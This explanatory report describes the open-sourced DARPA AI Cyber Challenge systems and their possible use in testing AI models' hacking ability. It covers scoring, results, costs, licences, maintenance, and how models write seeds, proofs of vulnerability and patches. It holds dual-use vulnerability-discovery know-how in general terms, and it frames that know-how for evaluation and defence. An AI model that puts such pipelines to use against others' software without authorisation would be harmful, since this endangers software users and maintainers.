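# Reusing the open-sourced AI Cyber Challenge systems to test what AI models can do in hacking

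## What are the AI Cyber Challenge systems, and why might they help test AI models?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition, held from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran it with the health research agency ARPA-H, calls this kind of software a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the competition with credits and technical advice. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, also had automatic systems compete against each other, but on compiled programs for a purpose-built operating system. AIxCC used the source code of real open-source projects and gave every team access to large language models.

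Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from a semifinal in August 2024 to the final in the summer of 2025. DARPA (2025) announced before the final that the seven had agreed to publish their systems as open source afterwards. Anyone can therefore download a system that a specialist team built around the models of mid-2025 and try to run it with a newer model. People who test AI models for dangerous hacking ability have a reason to do this, as do people who want to hack.

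### One bug, from crash to patch

A small invented bug can explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose a program opens picture files that each contain a caption, and the first byte of the file gives the caption's length. The program copies that many bytes into a space in memory that holds 64, but the programmer forgot to check that the length is no more than 64. A 20-byte caption does no harm. If the first byte gives a length of 200, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever is stored there.

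One way to find the bug is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer cannot operate a picture viewer's interface, so a developer first writes a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes straight to the caption-reading code. The fuzzer starts from a seed, here an ordinary picture with a short caption. It changes a few bytes, runs the result, and repeats this quickly, keeping the variants that reach new parts of the code. Eventually it sets the length byte above 64. The program may still show no sign of failure, because it might not use the overwritten memory just then. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a check that reports errors such as invalid memory access when they occur. The file that triggers the report is a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

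To turn a PoV into a working attack, an attacker would still have to choose the overflowing bytes so that the program does something useful to them, and get past the operating system's defences. The competition asked for PoVs and repairs, not break-ins, so even a perfect score would cover only part of what people mean by hacking.

The right repair, or patch, is a line of code that rejects captions too long for the space. A worse patch might reject every caption over 20 bytes. The PoV would no longer cause a crash, the program would still build, and the project's own tests would pass if they used only short captions. But users with 40-byte captions would lose their pictures. This patch is semantically incorrect, meaning that it passes every automatic check but either fails to fix the flaw properly or breaks something else. Often only a person who reads the code will notice the problem.

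If the file also ends in a checksum, a number computed from all the bytes before it, and the program rejects any file whose checksum is wrong, the program will discard almost every randomly changed file before it reaches the caption. A language model with access to the source code can work out the checksum rule and write a short script that produces a 200-byte caption with a matching checksum. Something similar happened in the competition. In *SoK*, the most detailed study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and finalists, ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the final's 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of them: 30 of the 40 in C code, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to need more internal structure. Six of the seven finalist systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, some of them behind compression,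 text encodings or elaborate file formats. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to the language models.

### The final

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June 2025. When it opened, the teams lost access to their own cloud machines. For the next 142.7 hours, each system received tasks and sent back answers over a network interface, and nobody could restart it if it crashed.

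The organisers prepared 53 challenge projects in C and Java, of which 48 counted for the score; the other five had no fuzz targets. The 48 came from 24 real code repositories, ranging from the small image library libexif (16,000 lines) to the network analyser Wireshark (4.9 million). Sixteen were "full scans", in which a flaw could be anywhere in the code. The other 32 were "delta scans", in which the system also received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. All the scored projects used OSS-Fuzz, Google's standard format for packaging open-source projects so that they can be built and fuzzed automatically. The finalist systems therefore never had to work out from scratch how to compile an unfamiliar project, and an evaluator who brings other code will have to package it in a similar way.

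The organisers planted most of the 63 flaws, writing them by hand and modelling them on historical vulnerabilities. A few others were real flaws that turned up while they prepared the challenges. Writing flaws by hand gave the judges a known answer and made that answer less likely to be in a model's training data. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the organisers added support for an invented protocol, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer. Systems could also score with flaws that nobody had planted, if they could use them to crash the program through one of the fuzz targets.

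Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the round. None used up either. Points went to four kinds of submission:

- A PoV earned 1 to 2 points. It had to reproduce the crash reliably, and the fault had to lie in the project's code and not in the fuzz target.
- A patch earned 3 to 6 points. The judges applied it, rebuilt the project, ran functional tests, and then tried it against the PoVs of all the teams as well as the organisers' own.
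- A correct verdict on a static-analysis report, meaning a warning from a tool that reads code without running it, earned half a point to 1 point. Some of these warnings were deliberately false.
- A "bundle" that matched a PoV, patch or report to the same flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong match could lose as many.

Late answers earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. A multiplier then reduced the total for each challenge according to the share of wrong submissions. This penalty grew faster as accuracy fell, from 6% at 50% accuracy to 13% at 40%. The weights reflect what the organisers thought would save software maintainers time. They do not measure how dangerous a system would be if attackers used it, because attackers have little use for patches.

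### The results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 22 of 59 and patched 15. Some early coverage says they found 77% in the final instead of 86%, because DARPA first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number. No team found all 54 alone. Atlantis, the winner, had 43 distinct valid PoVs, including any for flaws that weren't planted.

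| Team | System | Final score | PoV points | Patch points | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
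| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who warn against treating the ranking as a ranking of technical ability, because crashes and faults in the code connecting each system's parts account for much of the spread in scores. BugBuster, for instance, came second on PoV points but sixth overall, after losing most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

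DARPA also publicised an average cost of about $152 per task. The slides by the programme's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, so a single flaw could account for several. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted vulnerabilities gives roughly $6,600 each. This figure is cruder, because several teams paid to find the same flaw, but it is closer to what most people would understand by the cost of finding one. More than three quarters of the money was spent on computing rather than model output, which matters for later comparisons.

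Sources disagree on how many previously unknown flaws the systems found in the same round. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. The counts probably differ because checking continued long after the announcement. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, describes several rounds of testing that eventually reproduced 27 candidate issues, some of which the projects had already fixed or did not consider security problems.

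### Why a model's test score depends on what surrounds it

These systems may interest people who test AI models because the hacking ability a model shows depends on how it is tested. A model on its own only produces text. To find a flaw in a program, it needs instructions, a way to open files and run code, and a limit on how long it can continue. The elicitation harness is the set of prompts, tools, control code and budget that a tester places around a model to bring out its ability. (Fuzz targets are also often called "harnesses", but they are different.) *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that such scores describe the model and harness together, and that anyone reporting a score should identify both.

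The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test run shows a model can do and what a run with better tools, prompts or budget would show. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces concern about this gap to Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), three organisations that test advanced models. Apollo Research had observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with them.

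Budget is the most clearly measured part of the gap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on the institute's cyber tasks with increasing budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. At 80% reliability, one recent model could complete tasks that take a skilled human around 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and around four hours when given 50 million. AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test ends is a lower bound on the model's ability.

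AI developers accept this point in principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing with the "best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the tools and control code around a model. The policy also treats the results of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that misuse might bring out.

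In principle, the finalist systems are good candidates for that role. They include components that a tester in a hurry would not rebuild, such as fuzzers that run in parallel with the model and tools that sort hundreds of crashes into distinct flaws. They also give the model a clear way to check its work, because the sanitizer either reports an error or does not, and AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check itself. Because the systems are public, a determined attacker could download them for free, so a test meant to approximate what such an attacker could do should arguably include them.

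An elaborate system can make a model look much stronger than it is if other parts of the system find the flaws, which is the opposite of the elicitation gap. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw-finding pipeline built around a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters and tested on a program with nine planted weaknesses. The full pipeline, which included hand-written patterns and a prepared collection of exploits, found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the same model produced no confirmed crashes and named the right source line for only two of the weaknesses, so it would have been badly wrong to credit the model with all nine. An elaborate system can also make a model look weaker than it is, if the system breaks or restricts the model.

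Good tools and prompts may help some models more than others. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models on a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. It compared a bare prompt with a carefully engineered one that included a map of which functions in the program call each other. With the engineered prompt and map, the severity-weighted yield of security findings rose by 86% for the smallest model, Gemma-4-31B, by 36% for the mid-tier GLM-5.1 and by 20% for the cheap but strong Composer-2.5. It rose by only 2% for the frontier model, GPT-5.5, which is within the variation between runs. The scanner used in the study reads TypeScript code and has no fuzzers, so these figures do not carry over to the AIxCC systems, but the pattern of weaker models gaining more might.

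How useful the systems are for testing AI models depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can put a newer model into software that its developers tuned for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which were among the most used models in the final. The second is whether the system still improves on a 2026 model with just a terminal and a simple prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote after Anthropic had announced its Claude Mythos Preview model, expect that combining models with conventional tools will stay useful, but that stronger models will allow simpler designs. The third is who benefits. Safety evaluators often have early access to new models and the money to run them at length, but attackers can download the same code. If the systems mainly help weaker models, they help the models that are cheapest and hardest to keep from attackers.

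## What had to be released, and what has happened to it since?

DARPA made publication a condition of both the prize money and a place in the final. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required every team that got past the semifinal to publish both the system it had entered in the semifinal and the one it would enter in the final. The deadline was two weeks after the final ended in August 2025. Teams could use any licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. DARPA (2024) repeated the condition when it announced the semifinal results.

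Finalists had to publish their systems even if they did badly in the final, because the publication rule also applied to the $2 million semifinal prize each had won. To compete in the final, they also had to give DARPA everything needed to build and run their systems, along with a detailed publication plan. If a team missed the deadline, DARPA could publish the system itself.

The rule applied to source code and any models the teams made for the competition. It exempted commercial products that a system relied on and intellectual property that a team owned before the competition began in March 2024. In its guide to the final, DARPA also required teams that trained their own models to publish the weights, but allowed them to show the training data to the organisers alone. One team fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to help pick out the code that a patching model should read, according to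 Zhang and colleagues. For most of their work, the systems called commercial models over the internet. A downloaded system therefore contains the prompts and the code that sends them, but not models such as Claude or GPT, so the user has to supply an account. This suits evaluators who want to test a different model, but they can repeat the 2025 results only while the developers still offer their 2025 models.

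DARPA released the systems for defensive reasons. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said in DARPA's announcement of the results that the release would put the tools in defenders' hands immediately, at a time when finding and fixing flaws is slow, expensive and short of skilled people. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported that the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, hoped developers would run the systems while they were still writing their software, and that other people would experiment with the code and improve it. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. The guide to the final also lists founding new security companies among the competition's objectives. Nobody at DARPA gave testing AI models for dangerous abilities as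 a reason, so evaluators who use the systems this way are repurposing them.

### The release, and what came late

The systems came out in stages. Carney's slides from 8 August 2025 list Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell as available that day, FuzzingBrain on 10 August, and BugBuster and Lacrosse on 24 August. These were planned dates, but all seven teams did publish their systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven, and AIxCC's official *Open Source Archive* links to the semifinal and final versions of each.

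The rest took longer. DARPA said in August that the competition's infrastructure, challenges and activity records would follow "in the coming weeks". Carney's slides gave a date of October, conditional on disclosure to maintainers. Publishing the records too early could have revealed real flaws from the final before maintainers had fixed them. In early 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the systems, challenges and infrastructure as "being open-sourced", and said that the release date for some of their own data depended on DARPA's timetable.

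Besides the finalist systems, the archive now has most of what someone would need to stage a small version of the final. It includes the documents defining how a system receives a task and returns an answer, and the server software that handled this exchange in the final round. A separate program computes scores from a round's logs. A visualiser lets people browse the challenge projects and see how a system can detect each flaw. The archive also includes SHERPA, which writes fuzz targets automatically and could help an evaluator whose code has none.

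Some of the teams' own releases also help with this. RoboDuck's code includes a script that replays the task schedule from one of the unscored practice rounds, optionally at four times the original speed. Theori, the company that built RoboDuck, also published some records of what its AI agents did.

The archive mentions CRUMBS, the Cyber Reasoning Unified Model Benchmark System, only in an introductory list and doesn't describe what it measures. The name suggests it could be a standard way to compare models inside a cyber reasoning system, which is close to what a safety evaluator would want, but it is unclear whether it compares models at all. Chin and colleagues are developing a separate benchmark to compare cyber reasoning systems with each other under controlled conditions. A safety evaluator would instead need to hold the system fixed and change the model, although much of the same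 infrastructure might work for both.

The archive has no entry for the telemetry, the activity records that each system sent to the organisers during the final. DARPA required the systems to log their use of language models, including the prompts, the responses and how long each request took. With those logs, an evaluator could see what a model from mid-2025 did with a particular flaw, then give the same flaw to a newer model in the same system and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues found that teams had uploaded their telemetry selectively, so even a full release would have gaps.

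Now that the challenges and their hand-written flaws are public, an evaluator can't assume that the answers are absent from a late-2026 model's training data.

### Licences

An OSI-approved licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for any purpose, so no finalist could have released its system for defenders only. Licences differ in what they require of people who change the code. The MIT licence, which DARPA's guide gave as an example, requires little more than that copies keep the original copyright notice.

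Buttercup's licence is stricter. The software directory AlternativeTo's *Buttercup (CRS)* lists it under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). People who give a modified version to others, or let others use it over a network, must offer those users the modified source code under the same licence. This doesn't apply to private use, so a government institute could rewrite Buttercup's prompts to suit an unreleased model, run the result on its own machines, and keep the new prompts to itself. If it passed the modified system to a partner institute, it would have to offer the partner the source code too, and the partner could publish it. An institute that copied Buttercup's patching code into a larger test suite, and then published the suite, would probably have to put the combined program under the AGPL.

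The choice between MIT and AGPL hardly matters to an evaluator who keeps everything in-house. It matters more to anyone who wants to share a standard test kit built from several systems, since each team chose its own licence and the terms may be incompatible. DARPA required every team to put a file named LICENSE at the top level of its code, and a careful evaluator would read all of these files before combining code from different systems.

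### Who still looks after the code

In March 2026, more than half a year after the release, Chin and colleagues wrote that all seven systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The competition versions depend on cloud infrastructure that DARPA has since shut down. Atlantis, for example, needs more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it uses Azure's own software to add machines as it runs.

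That verdict is a little harsh on some of the teams. Chin and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem, because their paper introduces OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on an ordinary machine, and they come mostly from Georgia Tech, whose researchers helped to build Atlantis. In their own survey, they found that Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had standalone versions made after the competition, and that Artiphishell had a guide to running it locally. BugBuster, Lacrosse and Atlantis had neither.

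Buttercup has been the most visibly maintained of the systems. Its developer, the security company Trail of Bits, submitted its final entry a month before the winners were announced and spent that month on a version that works without DARPA's infrastructure. According to *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), this version needs 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and an account with at least one model provider, and the user can cap spending. It finds and patches a deliberately inserted flaw in a sample project in under ten minutes. Trail of Bits does not maintain the two versions that competed.

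Michael Brown, who led Buttercup's design, said in OpenSSF's *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026) that Trail of Bits would set aside a significant part of its $3 million prize for maintenance and had already accepted small contributions from outsiders. The interview appeared in February 2026, but Brown mentions that the code had been out for about a month, so he made this promise in the autumn of 2025. Trail of Bits still offers the system on its product page, *Buttercup*, for use on anything from a single laptop to a company's cluster of servers.

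The maintained version of Buttercup is a different program from the one that came second in the competition. Trail of Bits tuned the laptop version for the budget of a single software project rather than a competition, so its results can't be compared with the competition score. Maintenance also keeps changing the code, so an evaluator who tests one model in the spring and another in the autumn would have to use the same frozen copy for both to be sure that the model was the only difference.

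Theori, by contrast, published RoboDuck's final code as a historical snapshot with no support, and made it read-only on 6 February 2026. The company warns that parts may be out of date or depend on files that only its staff can access. It also warns that the code "can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour", because its developers tuned it for the competition's large model budget. The code includes alternative settings for cheaper models. Theori invites people who want to run such a system commercially to get in touch, which suggests that its continuing work is going into a product.

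Atlantis survives mainly through OSS-CRS. Chin and colleagues moved three of its bug-finding parts into the framework, leaving out some secondary components. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OSS-CRS had joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that works on the security of shared software, on 2 April 2026. This gives the project a home outside the university and may attract contributors from other teams. OpenSSF also supplies people to check the systems' reports and patches before they reach a project's maintainers. Diecks says this is necessary because the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were semantically incorrect.

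There are a few signs that people who did not build the systems have used them. A student team at the University of Florida wrote a script that sends the same task to both Atlantis and Buttercup. Its progress notes describe fairly ordinary problems, such as a wrong directory setting that kept Buttercup's reports from reaching the user interface, and outdated fuzz targets in nDPI, a network-traffic library. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026) invites teams to enter cyber reasoning systems in a new contest, with prizes from Team Atlanta. First place is worth $500, so the contest is unlikely to attract the kind of engineering effort that DARPA's multimillion-dollar prizes did.

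### Real flaws found since the competition

The best evidence that the released code still works is that people have used it to find previously unknown flaws in real software. Three counts are in circulation:

| System | Flaws found | Projects | Reported | Models | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, run through OSS-CRS | 10 | 8 | March 2026 | Claude and GPT-4o | $50 of model use per campaign, 24 hours per project |
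| OSS-CRS, run by Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | April 2026 | Not given | Not given |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The first row, from Chin and colleagues, is by far the best documented. They ran the bug-finding parts of Atlantis on eight projects in OSS-Fuzz format, including databases, parsers and cryptographic libraries, with 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory for each campaign. Of the ten flaws, three were high severity and most were memory errors in C code. The others included a mistake in how a program validated its data and another in how it converted numbers. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three of the flaws and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded to the reports on the other six.

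If each project got a single campaign, the exercise used at most $400 of model credits, or $40 per flaw. That excludes computing costs and people's time reviewing patches and writing to maintainers. Still, the result suggests that a system designed for a $50,000 model budget can do something useful with $50, a thousandth of that amount. RoboDuck would use up $50 in three minutes at the rate Theori warns about.

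The count of 25 flaws comes from Diecks, who names PHP, memcached and U-Boot (a program that starts up small devices) among the affected projects. It may include the earlier ten, so adding the two numbers could count some flaws twice. FuzzingBrain's 62 is the largest figure but has the weakest support, because it comes from a summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers, and not from the team that ran the system. The summary omits how many of the 62 the maintainers accepted and how many projects the team scanned without finding anything. OpenSSF's podcast episode *Cyber Reasoning Systems* also mentions bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS, but gives no number.

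Confirmation matters because maintainers have had bad experiences with machine-written reports. Chin and colleagues recall that the curl project shut down its bug bounty, which paid people who reported flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A finalist system avoids the worst of this problem because it produces a PoV. But a maintainer may still decide that a crash is a bug that doesn't affect security, and until the maintainers reply, a count of findings mixes such bugs with security flaws.

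The larger difficulty in measuring what the systems add to a model is that none of these campaigns had a control group. A fair comparison would spend the same time and money on the same projects using something simpler, such as ordinary fuzzing or the same model in a general coding agent (an off-the-shelf tool, such as Claude Code, that lets a model read, edit and run code). The projects' history is a partial substitute. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already fuzzed some of the eight projects for years, so the flaws left in them were probably hard for a plain fuzzer to find. But others had joined the service only recently, and their flaws may have been easy ones that nobody had looked for yet.

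Among the programs that Chin and colleagues added to OSS-CRS is a thin wrapper around libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer that uses no language model. They describe the wrapper as a baseline, and it could have served as a control, but their results do not include a run of it on the eight projects. The results also don't include a coding agent with the same $50, so we don't know how many of the ten flaws one would have found.

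## How does a finalist system use its AI model?

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) reports that each of the seven systems sent its models between 37,500 and 696,500 requests during the final. A typical request is for a small task, such as judging one suspicious function or writing a script that produces one kind of file. Ordinary software then tests the answer and often determines the next request.

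One of the flaws planted in curl shows the sequence. The organisers had added an invented protocol to curl. According to AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*, curl crashes if a server using that protocol sends it four particular responses, because the code then tries to use a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The task was a delta scan with 17 fuzz targets, and the organisers list one of them, `curl_fuzzer_ws`, as the way to reach the flaw.

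The fuzz target reads the server's responses from a file. The file must consist of records, each with a type code, then a length, then the data. A PoV therefore needs the right four responses inside correctly formed records. Anyone who reads the code can see what the responses are, and in *AIxCC curl details* curl's maintainer called the planted flaws "rather straight forward". But random changes to a file will almost never produce all four, and the laboratory fuzzing by Zhang and colleagues missed this flaw.

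### Finding and proving the flaw

The system first builds curl, a step that doesn't use the model. It compiles the code with the OSS-Fuzz scripts, once for each combination of fuzz target and sanitizer. FuzzingBrain used three sanitizers for C code, so 17 fuzz targets produce 51 programs. Atlantis also built versions for its various fuzzers and one that records which lines of code an input reaches. Fuzzers start on these programs as soon as they are ready and keep running through the later steps.

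All the systems except FuzzingBrain then have the model write seeds. The model receives the source code of the fuzz target, and sometimes the name of a function that no input has reached yet. It usually returns a short Python script that writes an input file. Models are unreliable at counting bytes, but a script can calculate the length of each record. The system runs the script, gives the file to the fuzzers and measures whether it reaches new code. A seed with only three of curl's four responses would not cause a crash, but a fuzzer could keep it and mutate it further.

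RoboDuck uses a more elaborate process for this step. Theori (2025) describes an "input encoder", a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the bytes a fuzz target expects. The agent that writes the encoder can use a debugger to check that a test value ends up in the right variable. RoboDuck then reuses the encoder in every later attempt on the same fuzz target.

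While the fuzzers run, five of the systems use models to list suspected flaws. For a delta scan, RoboDuck gives an agent the code change. The agent returns the function and file at fault, a description of the cause, and the conditions an input would have to meet to trigger the flaw. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the agent is asked for these conditions mainly to make the model consider whether any input could trigger the flaw. For curl, a good answer would name the function that handles the invented protocol and list the four responses.

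A full scan involves far more code, so RoboDuck sends the model one function or one large chunk at a time and asks for a single answer about each. It also uses warnings from Infer, a conventional static-analysis tool. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false alarms in RoboDuck's set-up, as were many of the model's.

RoboDuck filters these reports by prompting a language model to classify each one as "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it outputs one, and RoboDuck uses the probabilities of the two answers instead of the answer itself. It repeats the prompt several times to get a score between 0 and 1, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per report. Only the top 20% go on to an agent that can browse the source code, at about 50 cents per report. For 10,000 reports, the two stages would cost around $1,010, compared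 with $5,000 for sending everything to the agent.

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) follows a planted backdoor in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, through this filter. The backdoor got the maximum score, at a cost of $0.004. For another $0.80, an agent running on o4-mini traced the path from the fuzz target to the backdoor and listed the bytes an input would need.

Ordinary software can't check much at this stage. Some systems calculate whether a fuzz target can reach the suspicious function. But curl reaches the new protocol's code through function pointers, which simple analysis can't follow, so the model has to work out the path from the source code.

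The next step is to produce a PoV, and five systems use a model-driven agent for this. RoboDuck's agent receives the improved report and the input encoder. It can ask one helper agent about the source code and another, which operates a debugger, about failed attempts. It returns a candidate input, which the system runs to see whether the fuzz target crashes.

Failed attempts are useful if the model is told why they failed. When RoboDuck tried to trigger an integer overflow in FreeRDP, its debugging agent reported that the input never reached the suspicious function because the message lacked a required identifier, and explained where to put it. RoboDuck had a PoV after 40 minutes and about $4.25 of model use. With curl, the equivalent feedback would be that the third response did not match, so that the model could correct only that one.

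After a PoV causes a crash in Atlantis's own test, the system verifies it by replaying it in a copy of the organisers' environment and checking the program's exit code. The code distinguishes a sanitizer report from a timeout or running out of memory. For a delta scan, Atlantis also confirms that the older version of the project does not crash on the same file.

### Removing duplicates and repairing the flaw

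A fuzzer may find the same crash hundreds of times. To identify duplicates, most systems compare stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second check for crashes in different places that may have the same cause. FuzzingBrain gives both crash reports to three models and treats the crashes as duplicates if at least two models classify them that way. Systems can also mistake separate bugs for duplicates. The proxy program shadowsocks contained five separate planted overflows in one function, and several systems counted them as one because only the line numbers differed.

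Atlantis also uses its patches to recognise duplicate crashes. It runs each new crashing file against the programs it has already patched (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026, *PATCHISLAND*). If a patch stops the crash, that crash probably had the same cause as the one the patch was written to fix.

For the repair, the model receives the sanitizer report and whatever code it looks up. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell have the model diagnose the cause in a separate step before writing any code. The model returns a patch as a list of lines to remove and add. The system then applies the patch, rebuilds the project, replays the PoV and, except in BugBuster, runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the error message goes back to the model and the process repeats.

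A patch can also fail to apply. The standard patch format relies on line numbers, which models often get wrong, so RoboDuck uses the surrounding text to find where the change goes. In one run on the web server Nginx, the same text occurred in several places and the model's patches repeatedly failed to apply. The model eventually succeeded by splitting the change into four parts.

The curl flaw is easy to repair because the faulty code is an obvious backdoor and deleting it is enough. Two teams scored with patches for it but only one scored with a PoV, so at least one team repaired the flaw without a scoring PoV. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse can all write patches without a PoV. They delay submitting these patches because wrong submissions lose points. FuzzingBrain waits until half the time for the task has passed.

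RoboDuck also starts on a patch while it is still looking for a PoV. This saved time in the competition, but the first patch may be a guess. For one flaw in the database engine SQLite, a PoV found later showed that the patch was incomplete, so RoboDuck tried again with the PoV as a test.

No automatic check catches every semantically incorrect patch. Artiphishell fuzzes the patched program for another five minutes to check whether a slightly different input still crashes it. Like Atlantis, Artiphishell also has a model review the patch, but a model that made a mistake about the code when writing the patch may repeat it in the review.

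### How much each design leaves to the model

Most of the systems follow the steps above, but the teams divided the work between the model and ordinary software in very different ways. The spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Finding flaws | Patching | Spent on models | Share of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Several fuzzers and model-driven finders that share seeds | Eight agents, ranked in advance | $29,400 | 28% |
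| Buttercup | Fuzzing, with model-written seeds and PoVs | Four agents in a fixed sequence | $21,100 | 53% |
| RoboDuck | Agents that check and prove suspected flaws, with fuzzing as a backup | An agent that can question another about the code | $11,500 | 36% |
| FuzzingBrain | 10 model strategies beside a plain fuzzer | 13 model strategies | $12,200 | 16% |
| Artiphishell | Fuzzing, static analysis and agents | An agent and a simpler one-shot patcher | $2,900 | 5% |
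| BugBuster | Fuzzing, with model-written seeds | One agent in 16 configurations | $1,100 | 3% |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, while several models vote on suspected flaws | One workflow that tries cheaper models first | $600 | 8% |

RoboDuck leaves the most decisions to the model. Its PoV agent chooses whether to read more code, debug the last attempt or try something new. Theori says RoboDuck is the only finalist system that can go from source code to PoV without any fuzzing or similar techniques. Theori chose this design partly because the system would improve "for free" as models did.

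Buttercup's designers, Trail of Bits, were more sceptical of language models. Their *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* advises against expecting models "to do things they aren't good at". Ordinary code sets the order of the steps, and the model handles the parts that conventional tools do badly. One agent diagnoses a crash, another plans the repair, another writes it, and the last considers what went wrong if the repair fails. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup still submitted the largest patch in the competition, at over 300 lines.

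Oddly, Buttercup spent a larger share of its money on models than RoboDuck did. It also sent them 12.8 billion input tokens, more than any other system and about three times as many as Atlantis. Small tasks may be easier for a mid-tier model, but each request has to include enough code and background to make sense on its own. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how much a system depends on its model's judgement. Crashes also affect spending, and both Buttercup and RoboDuck largely stopped scoring partway through the final.

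Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) calls FuzzingBrain the most AI-forward of the finalists, while Zhang and colleagues consider RoboDuck the most agentic. Both descriptions seem fair. FuzzingBrain relies on models for almost everything beyond a basic fuzzer, and an AI assistant wrote about 90% of its code. But its 23 strategies are separate scripts that prompt the model in different ways and run in parallel across about 100 machines, so if one fails, another may work. RoboDuck depends more on a single agent recovering from its own mistakes.

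Team Atlanta included any technique that found something the others missed. Atlantis therefore runs three general-purpose fuzzers on C code, alongside tools that solve for the input needed to reach a given line, and bug finders that rely heavily on models. Its eight patching agents include Aider and SWE-agent, two existing coding agents that the team adapted. Artiphishell covers a similarly wide range with 53 components. In one of them, a model annotates the program to mark which internal values the fuzzer should track, an approach no other team tried.

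BugBuster and Lacrosse use models least in the search. BugBuster's model mostly supplies seeds to conventional fuzzers. Since ordinary fuzzing could reach many of the planted flaws, BugBuster's second place on PoV points is little evidence of what its model can do. Lacrosse passes work between several models, running them in parallel or substituting one for another, but it crashed too early in the final for its score to be good evidence about the design.

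### The parts tied to a particular model

Most of the systems send their requests through a model gateway, a proxy that passes them to a chosen model and tracks spending. Atlantis, for example, uses LiteLLM. Changing the model's name in the gateway's settings may be easy, but the teams also designed their code around the models available to them.

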